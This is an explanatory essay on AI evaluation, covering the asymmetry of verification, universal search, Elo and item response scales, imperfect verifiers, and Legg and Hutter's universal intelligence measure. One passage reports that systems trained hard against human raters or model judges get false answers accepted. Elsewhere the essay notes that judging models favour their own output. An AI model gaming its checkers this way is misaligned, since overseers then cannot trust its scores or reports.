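# Would a perfect, universal test of AI amount to general intelligence, and can machines be measured once they surpass their judges?

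## What the question means and the ideas needed to answer it

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, usually by setting it tasks and marking the results. Its methods come largely from school examinations and psychology, and with them came the assumption that whoever marks the work knows the subject better than whoever did it. That assumption is false for a system that surpasses its examiners, so it is unclear how well a mark reflects the system's ability.

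Suppose a marker wants to know which of two systems is better and gives both the same hundred mathematics problems, each with a single right answer. The systems agree on seventy and disagree on thirty. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the comparison depends on the other thirty, and the marker cannot solve any of those.

Markers can judge answers to some problems they couldn't solve themselves. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how hard it is to check an answer compared with finding one. A completed Sudoku is trivial to check, however long it took to fill in. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. With enough test cases, a marker can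 judge a program without reading its code. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem, but whoever wrote the key had to know the answers.

A universal evaluation is a hypothetical test that would judge any system correctly on any task. The first question is whether such a test would already be a general intelligence. The second is how to measure a system once it is better than the people who set and mark the test.

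### Evaluators and examinees

The evaluator is the person, program or AI model that sets, marks or interprets a test, and the examinee is the system being tested. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue in *Pseudointelligence* that it makes sense to call a system intelligent only if the evaluator is specified. They took the idea from pseudorandomness in computer science, where a sequence of digits counts as random enough if a given class of observers cannot tell it from a truly random one, even though a more capable observer might.

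In top-down evaluation, the evaluator knows the subject better than the examinee, as when a teacher marks arithmetic. This is also the usual arrangement when the evaluator is a machine. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators typically choose a judging model more capable than the one it assesses. In self-evaluation, a model or a close copy of it judges the model's answers or ability. The paper advises against this because models tend to favour their own output, and it extends the warning to models of the same family, which favour a similar style of language.

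Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare their systems, often become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Pesce (2026), in *Why Evals are Hard*, writes that MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, went from breakthrough to useless in about two years because its questions had entered the training data. Two systems that both score 99 per cent may still differ in capability, as Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. He distinguishes performance, which is how well a system did on a particular test, from capability, the underlying property that explains the result. On a set of mazes, performance might be the percentage solved, and capability the size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve. Adding easy mazes would raise the system's performance without changing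 its capability.

A universal evaluation could not be just a very long exam, because tasks can be combined in arbitrary ways. Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin. The number of samples needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Ten features with ten settings each give ten billion combinations. An evaluator that judged all of them correctly would have to handle problems nobody had foreseen, which is much of the reason to suspect that it would have to be intelligent.

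### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of the subject run together four claims that need separate arguments.

Claim (a) is that someone with a perfect judge of all answers could use it to build a solver of all problems. They could generate candidate answers, submit each one to the judge and keep whatever it accepted. The classic way to organise the trials is Levin's search, which divides computing time among all possible programs. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes a related, practical "verifier's law", which predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The reasoning is that a fast, dependable check supplies the signal for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

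Claim (b) is that judging all answers requires the ability to produce them, so the judge must contain a solver from the start. Sudoku shows that (a) can hold where (b) fails. A program that checks rows, columns and boxes contains no method for filling a grid, but a patient owner could solve puzzles with it by trying grid after grid. Defenders of (b) can accept this, because their claim is about judging everything, including essays and diets. The bluntest version is in Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which is about safety audits rather than marking answers. It holds that any supervisor adequate to audit a general AI "is itself a general AGI". *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) makes a related but milder claim. It examines whether one learner can assess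 another without repeating the other's whole range of experience. According to its title, an efficient test requires the two to be cognitively close.

According to claim (c), passing a perfect test would prove that the examinee has general intelligence. What this means depends on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined. Roughly, AGI is a system with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, but *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) finds no agreed definition. OpenAI describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as a point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. None of the three specifies whether the human used for comparison is the best at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. Fletcher and Khan also regard good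 benchmark results as insufficient evidence of AGI. A believer in (c) can agree, since no existing benchmark is perfect. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a perfect test cannot exist as a computer program, because any computable procedure for certifying AGI, including one that a system runs on itself, must pass at least one system that is not AGI or fail at least one that is. Claim (c) only states what would follow from passing a perfect test, so this result would leave it true but useless.

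Claim (d) is that testing AI has become so hard that general intelligence must have arrived. Pesce (2026) writes in *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, "The difficulty is itself the evidence." Psychologists have tried for 150 years to measure human general intelligence and have not agreed on what it is. He argues that AI evaluation now fails for the same reasons, so it must be trying to measure the same thing. In *Evaluating Intelligence*, Pesce (2026) compares AI benchmarks to the SAT, the American college admission test. Preparation made the SAT less informative, as training data did to MMLU. Claim (d) depends on AI tests continuing to fail for the same reasons as attempts to measure human general intelligence, so it requires neither a perfect test nor an AI that passes one.

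### How intelligence came to be measured by tests

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, proposed a theory of what different abilities have in common. He compared how 22 preparatory school pupils did in Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling two musical tones apart. Every pair of abilities was positively correlated. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect agreement, the correlation was 0.83 between Classics and French and 0.40 between music and the discrimination of tones. Spearman attributed the pattern to a common factor, which he called General Intelligence and later psychologists call g. Each ability draws on it to a different degree, Classics almost entirely and music about half. The factor describes how the members of a group differ, so it can't be computed for a single examinee. Turing (1950), in *Computing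 Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test that needed neither a group nor a theory of abilities. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to say which is which. He expected that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

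Turing's judge is a person of ordinary ability, and the verdict can be no better than what that person notices. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, after about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. An interrogator who does not do the sum will miss the mistake. The game also judges machines by how human they seem. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and he granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game satisfactorily anyway. That reply covers machines that succeed in seeming human, but does not explain how to measure anything a machine does better than a person, because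 an inhumanly good answer counts against the machine in this game.

### What kind of number a score is

Spearman worked largely from class rankings. A ranking is a weaker kind of measurement than a temperature or a weight, and these differences matter for any claim that one system is "twice as good" as another. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published the usual classification of kinds of measurement in 1946. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the principle behind it, which is to use only statistics that come out the same under every equally legitimate way of assigning the numbers.

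Positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. The winner is numbered 1 and the runner-up 2 whether they finish a hundredth of a second apart or a full minute apart. Any renumbering that keeps the order gives the same information.

Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which differences can be compared as well as order. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero of each scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

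Kilograms form a ratio scale, which has a true zero. A ten-kilogram object weighs twice as much as a five-kilogram one, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

Test marks are hard to assign to one type of scale. A mark of 80 is twice 40 as a count of right answers, but the same marks may only rank the ability behind those answers, since the questions that separate 40 from 80 may be far easier than those that separate 80 from 100. *Frequently Asked Questions About Level of Measurement* reproduces Stevens's table of examples, which lists raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals. The table lists standard scores, which express a result as a distance from the group's average, as interval, but with a question mark. Calling one system twice as intelligent as another requires a ratio scale, and by one argument intelligence has no unit at all.

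### From wins to ratings

There is a way to get more than an order out of nothing but wins and losses. A paired-comparison model gives each player one number, a rating, and turns the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. If the ratings are a and b, the chance that the player rated a wins is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^-(a-b))

where e is about 2.718. Equal ratings give one half. With a gap of 1 the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 per cent. The Elo system, which began in chess, uses the same curve on a stretched scale, so that a gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

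The Elo procedure calculates the ratings from game results. Every player starts with a provisional rating. After each game, the program subtracts the player's chance of winning, as predicted by the formula, from the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), multiplies the difference by a small constant and adds the product to the player's rating. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than an expected win does. With a constant of 0.1, a player with a 73 per cent chance of winning gains 0.027 for a win and drops 0.073 for a loss.

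The formula uses only the gap between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no true zero, and a player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000. Equal gaps do mean equal odds, so ratings carry more information than race positions, which give only the order. The formula also assumes that one number per player is enough to predict results. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce the results.

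A test question can also be the opponent, with a right answer counting as a win for the examinee and a wrong answer as a loss. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models individual test questions, places ability and difficulty on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is the formula above with the examinee's ability in place of a and the question's difficulty in place of b, as the lecture *Module 3 Item Response Theory and ELO* explains. Pelanek's *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems* treats questions as opponents in this way to estimate students' skill and the questions' difficulty together from one stream of answers.

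A saturated test has almost no power to detect differences in ability. If two systems' abilities are one unit apart, they would score about 50 and 73 per cent on questions pitched at the weaker system's level. On questions five units easier, they would score 99.3 and 99.8 per cent, a difference of less than half a question in a hundred. Harder questions restore the difference, but only if somebody can mark them. The formula assumes that each win and loss is recorded correctly. In chess, the rules settle who won, but on the marker's thirty disputed problems a person or a program has to decide which answer is right, and every mistaken verdict goes into the ratings as a win for the wrong system.

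## Turning a perfect checker into a problem solver

Claim (a) proposes building a solver from a perfect judge. The standard way to do this is universal search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem*, Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought the idea too abstract to help determine how hard particular problems are. Universal search does work, but it requires too much computation for most uses.

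### How universal search works

Universal search applies to problems where a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. For example, factoring a large number means finding two smaller numbers that multiply to give it, and the checker multiplies the proposed pair and compares the result with the original number. The search runs every possible program, passes each program's output to the checker, and stops when the checker accepts one, so it needs no built-in method for factoring.

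There are infinitely many programs, so the search runs in rounds and limits each program's time. In round k, every program of up to k bits gets 2^(k-l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the time. In round 30, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps, a 20-bit program about a thousand and a 30-bit program just one. In the programming language used, no program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that round k takes at most 2^k steps in total.

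Suppose that some program of length l prints a right answer, and the checker confirms it, within t steps. The search reaches that answer in the first round that allows the program t steps, which happens after roughly

2^l × t

steps in total. The logarithm of this number, to base 2, is l + log t. The Levin complexity of an answer, written Kt, is the smallest value of that sum over all programs that produce the answer. If a 20-bit program finds the answer in 1,024 steps, Kt is at most 30 bits and the search takes on the order of a billion steps. Someone who knew which program to run would need 1,024. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses Kt to set the difficulty of test questions for AI systems.

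One program can solve a whole family of problems, such as factoring numbers of any size. Its length l stays the same as the problems grow, so the factor 2^l does too. Universal search is therefore at most a constant factor slower than the best possible solver, even if nobody has discovered that solver. But the constant can be enormous. For a program of 100 characters, at eight bits each, the factor is 2^800, which has 241 digits.

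Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", he writes, and yet people prove theorems, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. The search time depends heavily on the language the programs are written in, because every wasted bit doubles it. He leaves open whether any algorithm for these problems is so good that no other could run ten times faster, even on a subset of cases.

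### What the search costs

The crudest solver tries every possible answer instead of searching through programs. A 100-bit answer, the length of a twelve- or thirteen-character password, has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible values. At 10^12 checks a second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10^10 years, roughly three times the age of the universe. Trying every 40-bit answer at the same speed would take about one second.

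Whether a cleverer method exists depends on what the solver can see. Suppose a checker accepts only the number x for which 3x + 5 = 2,000,000. A solver that can read the equation subtracts 5, divides by 3 and gets 666,665. If it can only submit numbers and get back yes or no, each no rules out just one candidate. It then has to try candidates in some order, and no order is good for every possible answer. Universal search helps here only when the answer has a short description, such as a 100-bit string made of fifty ones followed by fifty zeros. Most 100-bit strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

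Levin credits Michael Dekhtiar with a 1969 proof that inverting simple functions can take exponential time when the solver has only this kind of access. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved it independently in the United States. The proof does not cover a solver that can read the checker's code, and nobody has a comparable result for that case.

### 3-SAT, a problem whose structure is in plain view

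3-SAT is the usual test case for how much a solver can gain by reading the problem. It asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition gives values for three variables and requires at least one to match, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, and checking one takes a single pass through the list.

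3-SAT can be solved much faster than by exhaustive search. By mid-2026, researchers had proved that a problem with n variables takes at most about 1.307^n steps, ignoring smaller factors. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with 10^30 for exhaustive search. The number of steps still grows exponentially, however, and under the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, this is true of every algorithm for 3-SAT. Formally, this means that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

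In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Its algorithm handles n variables in a time whose main factor is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough problems the algorithm beats 2^(cn) however small c is. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result does not extend to every problem with easily checked answers. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

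It also doesn't make any real search faster. Using the paper's settings, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best bound still tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. In practice, people solve such problems with conflict-driven clause learning. Whenever a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the program finds the cause and adds a condition that rules out every assignment with the same fault. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat this technique.

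The larger question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose answers can be checked in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) can also be solved in polynomial time. It remains open. If the answer is yes, universal search already solves 3-SAT in polynomial time whenever a solution exists, because some program does so and universal search is slower than that program by only a constant factor. Fortnow believes that the answer is no. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he adds that neither answer would settle what is practical. If the answer is yes, the algorithm might still be too slow to use, and if it is no, programs could still do well on the problems people care about.

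Proving that a search is unavoidable is hard because the proof must cover every possible algorithm. Allender and Williams (2026), in *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”*, object that one recent attempt makes an unwarranted assumption about all algorithms for the problem. In an older case, recounted by Levin, Kolmogorov challenged a seminar with his belief that multiplying two numbers requires a number of steps proportional to the square of their length, and Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way. It would therefore be rash to dismiss claim (a) just because everyone expects the search to be slow.

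### Good guesses matter more than fast checks

Mathematical proof comes closest to having a perfect checker. Programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, have existed for decades. For most of that time they did not lead to the automatic discovery of important theorems, because there are too many possible proofs to try. That changed when language models became good at proposing proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a separate refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, also formalised in Lean. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input and 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output, a tiny fraction of what a blind search would need.

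So where claim (a) now works in practice, most of the ability is in whatever proposes the candidates. A perfect checker makes it safe to use an unreliable guesser and can be used to train a better one, but someone with only the checker would still need the 4 × 10^10 years.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers are imperfect, and their mistakes matter more when they are used to search through many candidates. Suppose exactly one of a million candidates is correct, and the checker always accepts it but also accepts 0.1 per cent of the wrong ones. The checker will then accept about 1,000 wrong answers along with the right one, so an accepted answer has roughly one chance in a thousand of being correct, even though the checker is right 99.9 per cent of the time. With 2^100 candidates, the rate of false acceptances would have to be below one in 10^30 for the right answer to be more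 or less the only one accepted.

The same arithmetic limits a language model that keeps trying until its answer passes a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined this in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) for programming problems, where the checker is a set of test cases that may miss bugs. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10 per cent of its attempts, and the tests pass every correct program and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 correct programs and 45 wrong ones pass, so about 69 per cent of the accepted programs are correct. Using more computing to make more attempts raises the chance that at least one program passes, but the percentage of accepted programs that are correct stays the same.

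The result can be worse than a plateau. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* compares two ways of using many samples from small language models. In one, a trained checker picks out promising lines of reasoning, and the other just samples repeatedly. The checker helps when there are few samples, but its advantage shrinks as the number rises, and eventually the guided search does worse than plain sampling. A larger pool contains more of the wrong answers that the checker ranks too highly.

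*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a checker that can withstand this. What it accepts must reliably be true, running it must take far less work than producing a candidate, and a system trained against it must be unable to get false answers accepted. The paper finds all three only in formal settings such as proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Human raters and model judges fail the last condition when a system is trained against them hard enough.

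Imperfect checkers are still useful when the search is modest. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini v1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, generate many answers at random, check each one itself and submit the best. This raised its reasoning scores above those of o1-Preview, an OpenAI model built for reasoning. The model did better by judging its own answers than by answering once, which is a small, practical version of claim (a).

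### Does judging require the ability to solve?

Claim (b) is that a judge of all answers must contain a solver from the start. The phrase "AGI-complete evaluation" sounds similar, but Leibo (2024), in a short talk of that title, used it for a method of evaluation that would keep improving as AI improves. His subject was the effect of AI on society. One person's AI assistant can book tables at a dozen restaurants and cancel all but one with little effect, but if everyone's does, restaurants start charging for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone. Testing the assistant alone would not reveal this. Leibo proposed simulating the society with AI agents, so that the simulation would become more realistic as the agents did.

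This supports a limited form of (b). To judge a plan by its effects on people, an evaluator needs to predict how people will react, which takes much of the knowledge a good planner needs. But it doesn't follow that the evaluator could have come up with the plan.

A more general argument for (b) uses the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome where it should be, as a thermostat does with temperature. According to the theorem, roughly, the simplest regulator among the best possible ones must be a model of the system it regulates. An evaluator can be described as a regulator whose desired outcome is "pass" when the examinee has some property and "fail" when it does not. To judge whether an AI can add two-digit numbers, the evaluator needs only arithmetic. To judge whether the AI has correctly fixed a bug,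 it needs a realistic model of the software. To judge whether the AI is honest, it needs some model of how the AI stores beliefs and acts on them. By this reasoning, a universal evaluator would need a model of everything, including the examinee.

The argument's weak point is the word "model", which in the theorem means only that the state of the system determines the regulator's response. Very different states can call for the same response, so the model may leave out nearly everything about the system. For example, a Sudoku checker can judge any completed grid perfectly with a model that records only whether each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit. The argument does show that an evaluator must be able to tell apart all the cases that deserve different marks. That is an enormous demand on a universal evaluator, but it does not require the ability to invent solutions.

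There is also a general reason to expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning (2026)* treats reasoning as a chain of deductions from premises to a conclusion. Finding the chain means choosing steps that all fit together, while checking it means examining each step in turn. If each of 20 steps offered ten options, there would be 10^20 possible chains, but a checker would have to examine only the 20 steps it was given.

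### Measurements in language models

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether language models are better at checking answers than at producing them. They had a model answer each question 128 times and rate every answer, then discarded the answers it rated poorly. They defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement in accuracy from this filtering. If filtering raises accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent, the gap is 5 points.

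On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering, even though they got some answers right. Among larger models, the gain as a share of the possible improvement grew with the computing power used in training, at least for some methods of judging. On trivia questions, models of every size gained almost nothing. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41 per cent correctly and gained less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues reasoned that checking adds little because a model either has the fact or lacks it.

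Their Sudoku result is more surprising. On four-by-four puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model was right 9 per cent of the time, and filtering raised this to about 26 per cent. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. A program can easily check a four-by-four grid, but these models could not do it reliably enough to improve their results. How easy a problem is to check in theory is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular judge can check it. Song and colleagues also repeatedly retrained models on the answers they had approved. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, so models can improve themselves only a little without outside information.

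Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a different result for facts. They taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce it, and the gap closed with enough training. They saw a similar pattern when they asked GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, about basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of incorrect ones. Some of that difference is due to the format, since a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a score. Davidson and colleagues also supplied the wrong answers, whereas the models in *Mind the Gap* had to reject their own, which are presumably the ones they find most convincing.

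The most relevant evidence on stronger examinees comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models judged one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Mistakes were harder to catch when a better model had written the answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves in ways that were easy to spot, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned from it consistently.

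Zhou and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers to them. One reason is that the judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were given. On hard problems their own answer was frequently wrong, which led them to reject correct work. Being a better solver helped little on those problems, and judging accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The models are old, and newer ones would do better on the same problems. But a judge that checks by solving the problem itself doesn't benefit when checking is easier than solving, and it will struggle with problems that the examinee can solve and it can't.

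### Which readings of the two claims survive

In principle, (a) is correct, because universal search with a perfect checker will eventually find an answer to any problem that has one. To be practical, the search also needs either a problem whose structure the solver can exploit or a guesser good enough to keep the number of candidates small. With an imperfect checker, (a) fails once the checker accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

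Sudoku shows that (b) is false if it means that every checker contains a solver. But a checker for one kind of problem only judges complete answers to that problem, while a universal judge would have to judge answers to any question. Suppose the right answer to some problem is a string of 100 bits. The judge must also be able to mark the answer "yes" to the question "Is the first bit of the right answer a 1?" If it rejects "yes", the first bit is 0. Asking the same question about each of the other bits gives the whole string after 100 verdicts, whereas checking complete strings one at a time could take about 10^30. If a problem has several right answers, the questions can be about the one that comes first in numerical order. Computer scientists use the same method to turn a program that only decides whether a 3-SAT problem has a solution into one that finds one.

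For a universal judge, (a) takes little work and (b) is very nearly true, because the judge needs only a short routine that asks it questions to become a solver. But such a judge is much harder to build than any ordinary checker. It would have to determine whether a 3-SAT problem has a solution in which the first variable is true, which is as hard as solving 3-SAT. It would also have to determine whether any given program will ever stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

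## Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence

A universal test of intelligence already exists in theory. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) propose a formula that gives any agent, whether a program, a person or a dog, a single score for its performance across every task a computer could generate. They condensed informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted an absolute score because an IQ only compares a person with other people, and machines have no comparable population.

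### How the formula works

In this theory, an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, guessing one is right half the time, while guessing zero or two is right a quarter of the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. An environment's rewards cannot add up to more than 1, so a correct guess in round k could earn 1/2^k. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one would then have an expected total reward of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses two would have 0.25. Because the environment calculates the rewards, an examiner can score an agent without knowing the best strategy.

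The score of an agent π, written Υ(π), combines its results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it, and the sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a program can compute. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has very high complexity. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

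The weighting has to be uneven, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, an IQ test that shows 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others scores 0.25. A generalist that earns 0.5 in all three scores 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.20. The specialist scores higher because the one environment it handles is the simplest and so has the most weight.

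Real specialized programs usually score worse. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that only records which action has been best rewarded after each observation.

### The agent with the highest score

We can also read the formula as a lottery. Someone draws an environment at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and puts the agent in it without identifying it. The agent's score is its expected reward, up to a constant factor. The best possible agent would therefore start with every environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K). After each observation, it would lower the weight of the environments in which that observation was unlikely. It would always take the action with the highest expected future reward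 under the current weights. Hutter described this agent in 2000 and called it AIXI. He and Legg derived their measure from his theory, so AIXI gets the highest score by construction.

AIXI is an agent that shares a formula with the measure, but the measure itself only scores agents. Using it to build one takes a further step, which is an example of claim (a), that a perfect judge can be used to build a solver. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, so a finite number of steps determines nearly the whole score. Someone with a device that calculated these scores could list every possible table of the agent's responses for those steps, score each table and keep the best. With enough steps, the best table's score would be arbitrarily close to AIXI's. With two actions, two possible responses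 from the environment and ten steps, there are already 2^1023 tables, a number with 308 digits.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

No computer program can be such a device, because no program can compute K in every case. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some environment, a search would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never finish, and Turing's 1936 result means that no general method can tell which. The search can find shorter and shorter programs, but it may never confirm that it has found the shortest. AIXI uses the same weights, so no program can be AIXI either. Even if the weights were given, AIXI would have to consider every possible future in every environment.

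Legg and Hutter accept this and offer the formula as a definition, leaving a practical test for later. They compare it with defining a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for a large number of them. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Defining intelligence as success on a fixed test would have the same weakness.

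### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs the program. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the machine changes K by no more than the interpreter's length. This difference hardly matters for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, and is negligible for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

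Changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose another machine gives the first of the three environments a complexity of 5 bits and the last one 2 bits. The generalist still scores 0.20, but the specialist drops from 0.25 to 0.03, although neither agent's behavior has changed. Scores are quantities of reward, so the ratio between two scores is meaningful, but it holds only for one reference machine. The generalist's score is 0.8 times the specialist's on the first machine and 6.5 times on the second.

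Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the order of agents could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that without such a restriction the score is "entirely subjective". They start with AIXI built for one reference machine and construct an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, but the maximum reward forever after any other first action. They then choose a second reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

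They also proved that, conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, and any chosen margin, some reference machine puts the agent's score within that margin of the maximum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from a fixed policy, then gives no reward ever again. If AIXI's prior gives this environment enough weight, AIXI will follow the policy as long as the rewards are tolerable, and so never find out that departing from it wouldn't have ended them.

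These are rigged machines, and the theorems don't imply that two ordinary programming languages would give such different results. But it is hard to find a rule that excludes the rigged ones. One idea is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short interpreter. However, a machine rigged to make AIXI follow a particular policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs an interpreter of only about 10 bits. The rule also doesn't specify which machine is the standard. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural choice from how easily machines imitate one another, and found that his method had no solution. Somebody therefore has to choose the machine, and that choice determines which tasks count most.

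One defence is to let agents train on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect that AIXI would then score highly on any reference machine, but they concede that the choice of machine still matters for agents with limited abilities.

### The weight of simple tasks

Even on an agreed machine, a few very simple tasks determine most of the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, calculate that the roughly 16 environments of 4 bits or less would have about 95 per cent of the weight, so a genius who was careless at trivial tasks would do badly. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, makes the same objection with a limit of 100 bits. Almost all environments have a complexity above that limit, but the others almost completely determine the score.

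A different set of weights would have the same problem, because whenever infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, some finite set of environments holds 95 per cent of it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out all environments below a minimum complexity, which also makes the choice of reference machine matter less. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it is unclear where to put the minimum, that the remaining environments would be too hard for weak examinees, and that testing in complex environments takes longer.

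Alexander's own solution avoids weights by treating environments as voters who each choose between two agents. It uses a result from election theory to combine infinitely many votes without letting any one environment decide alone. The method only ranks agents, and nobody can work out the ranking because it depends on a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one.

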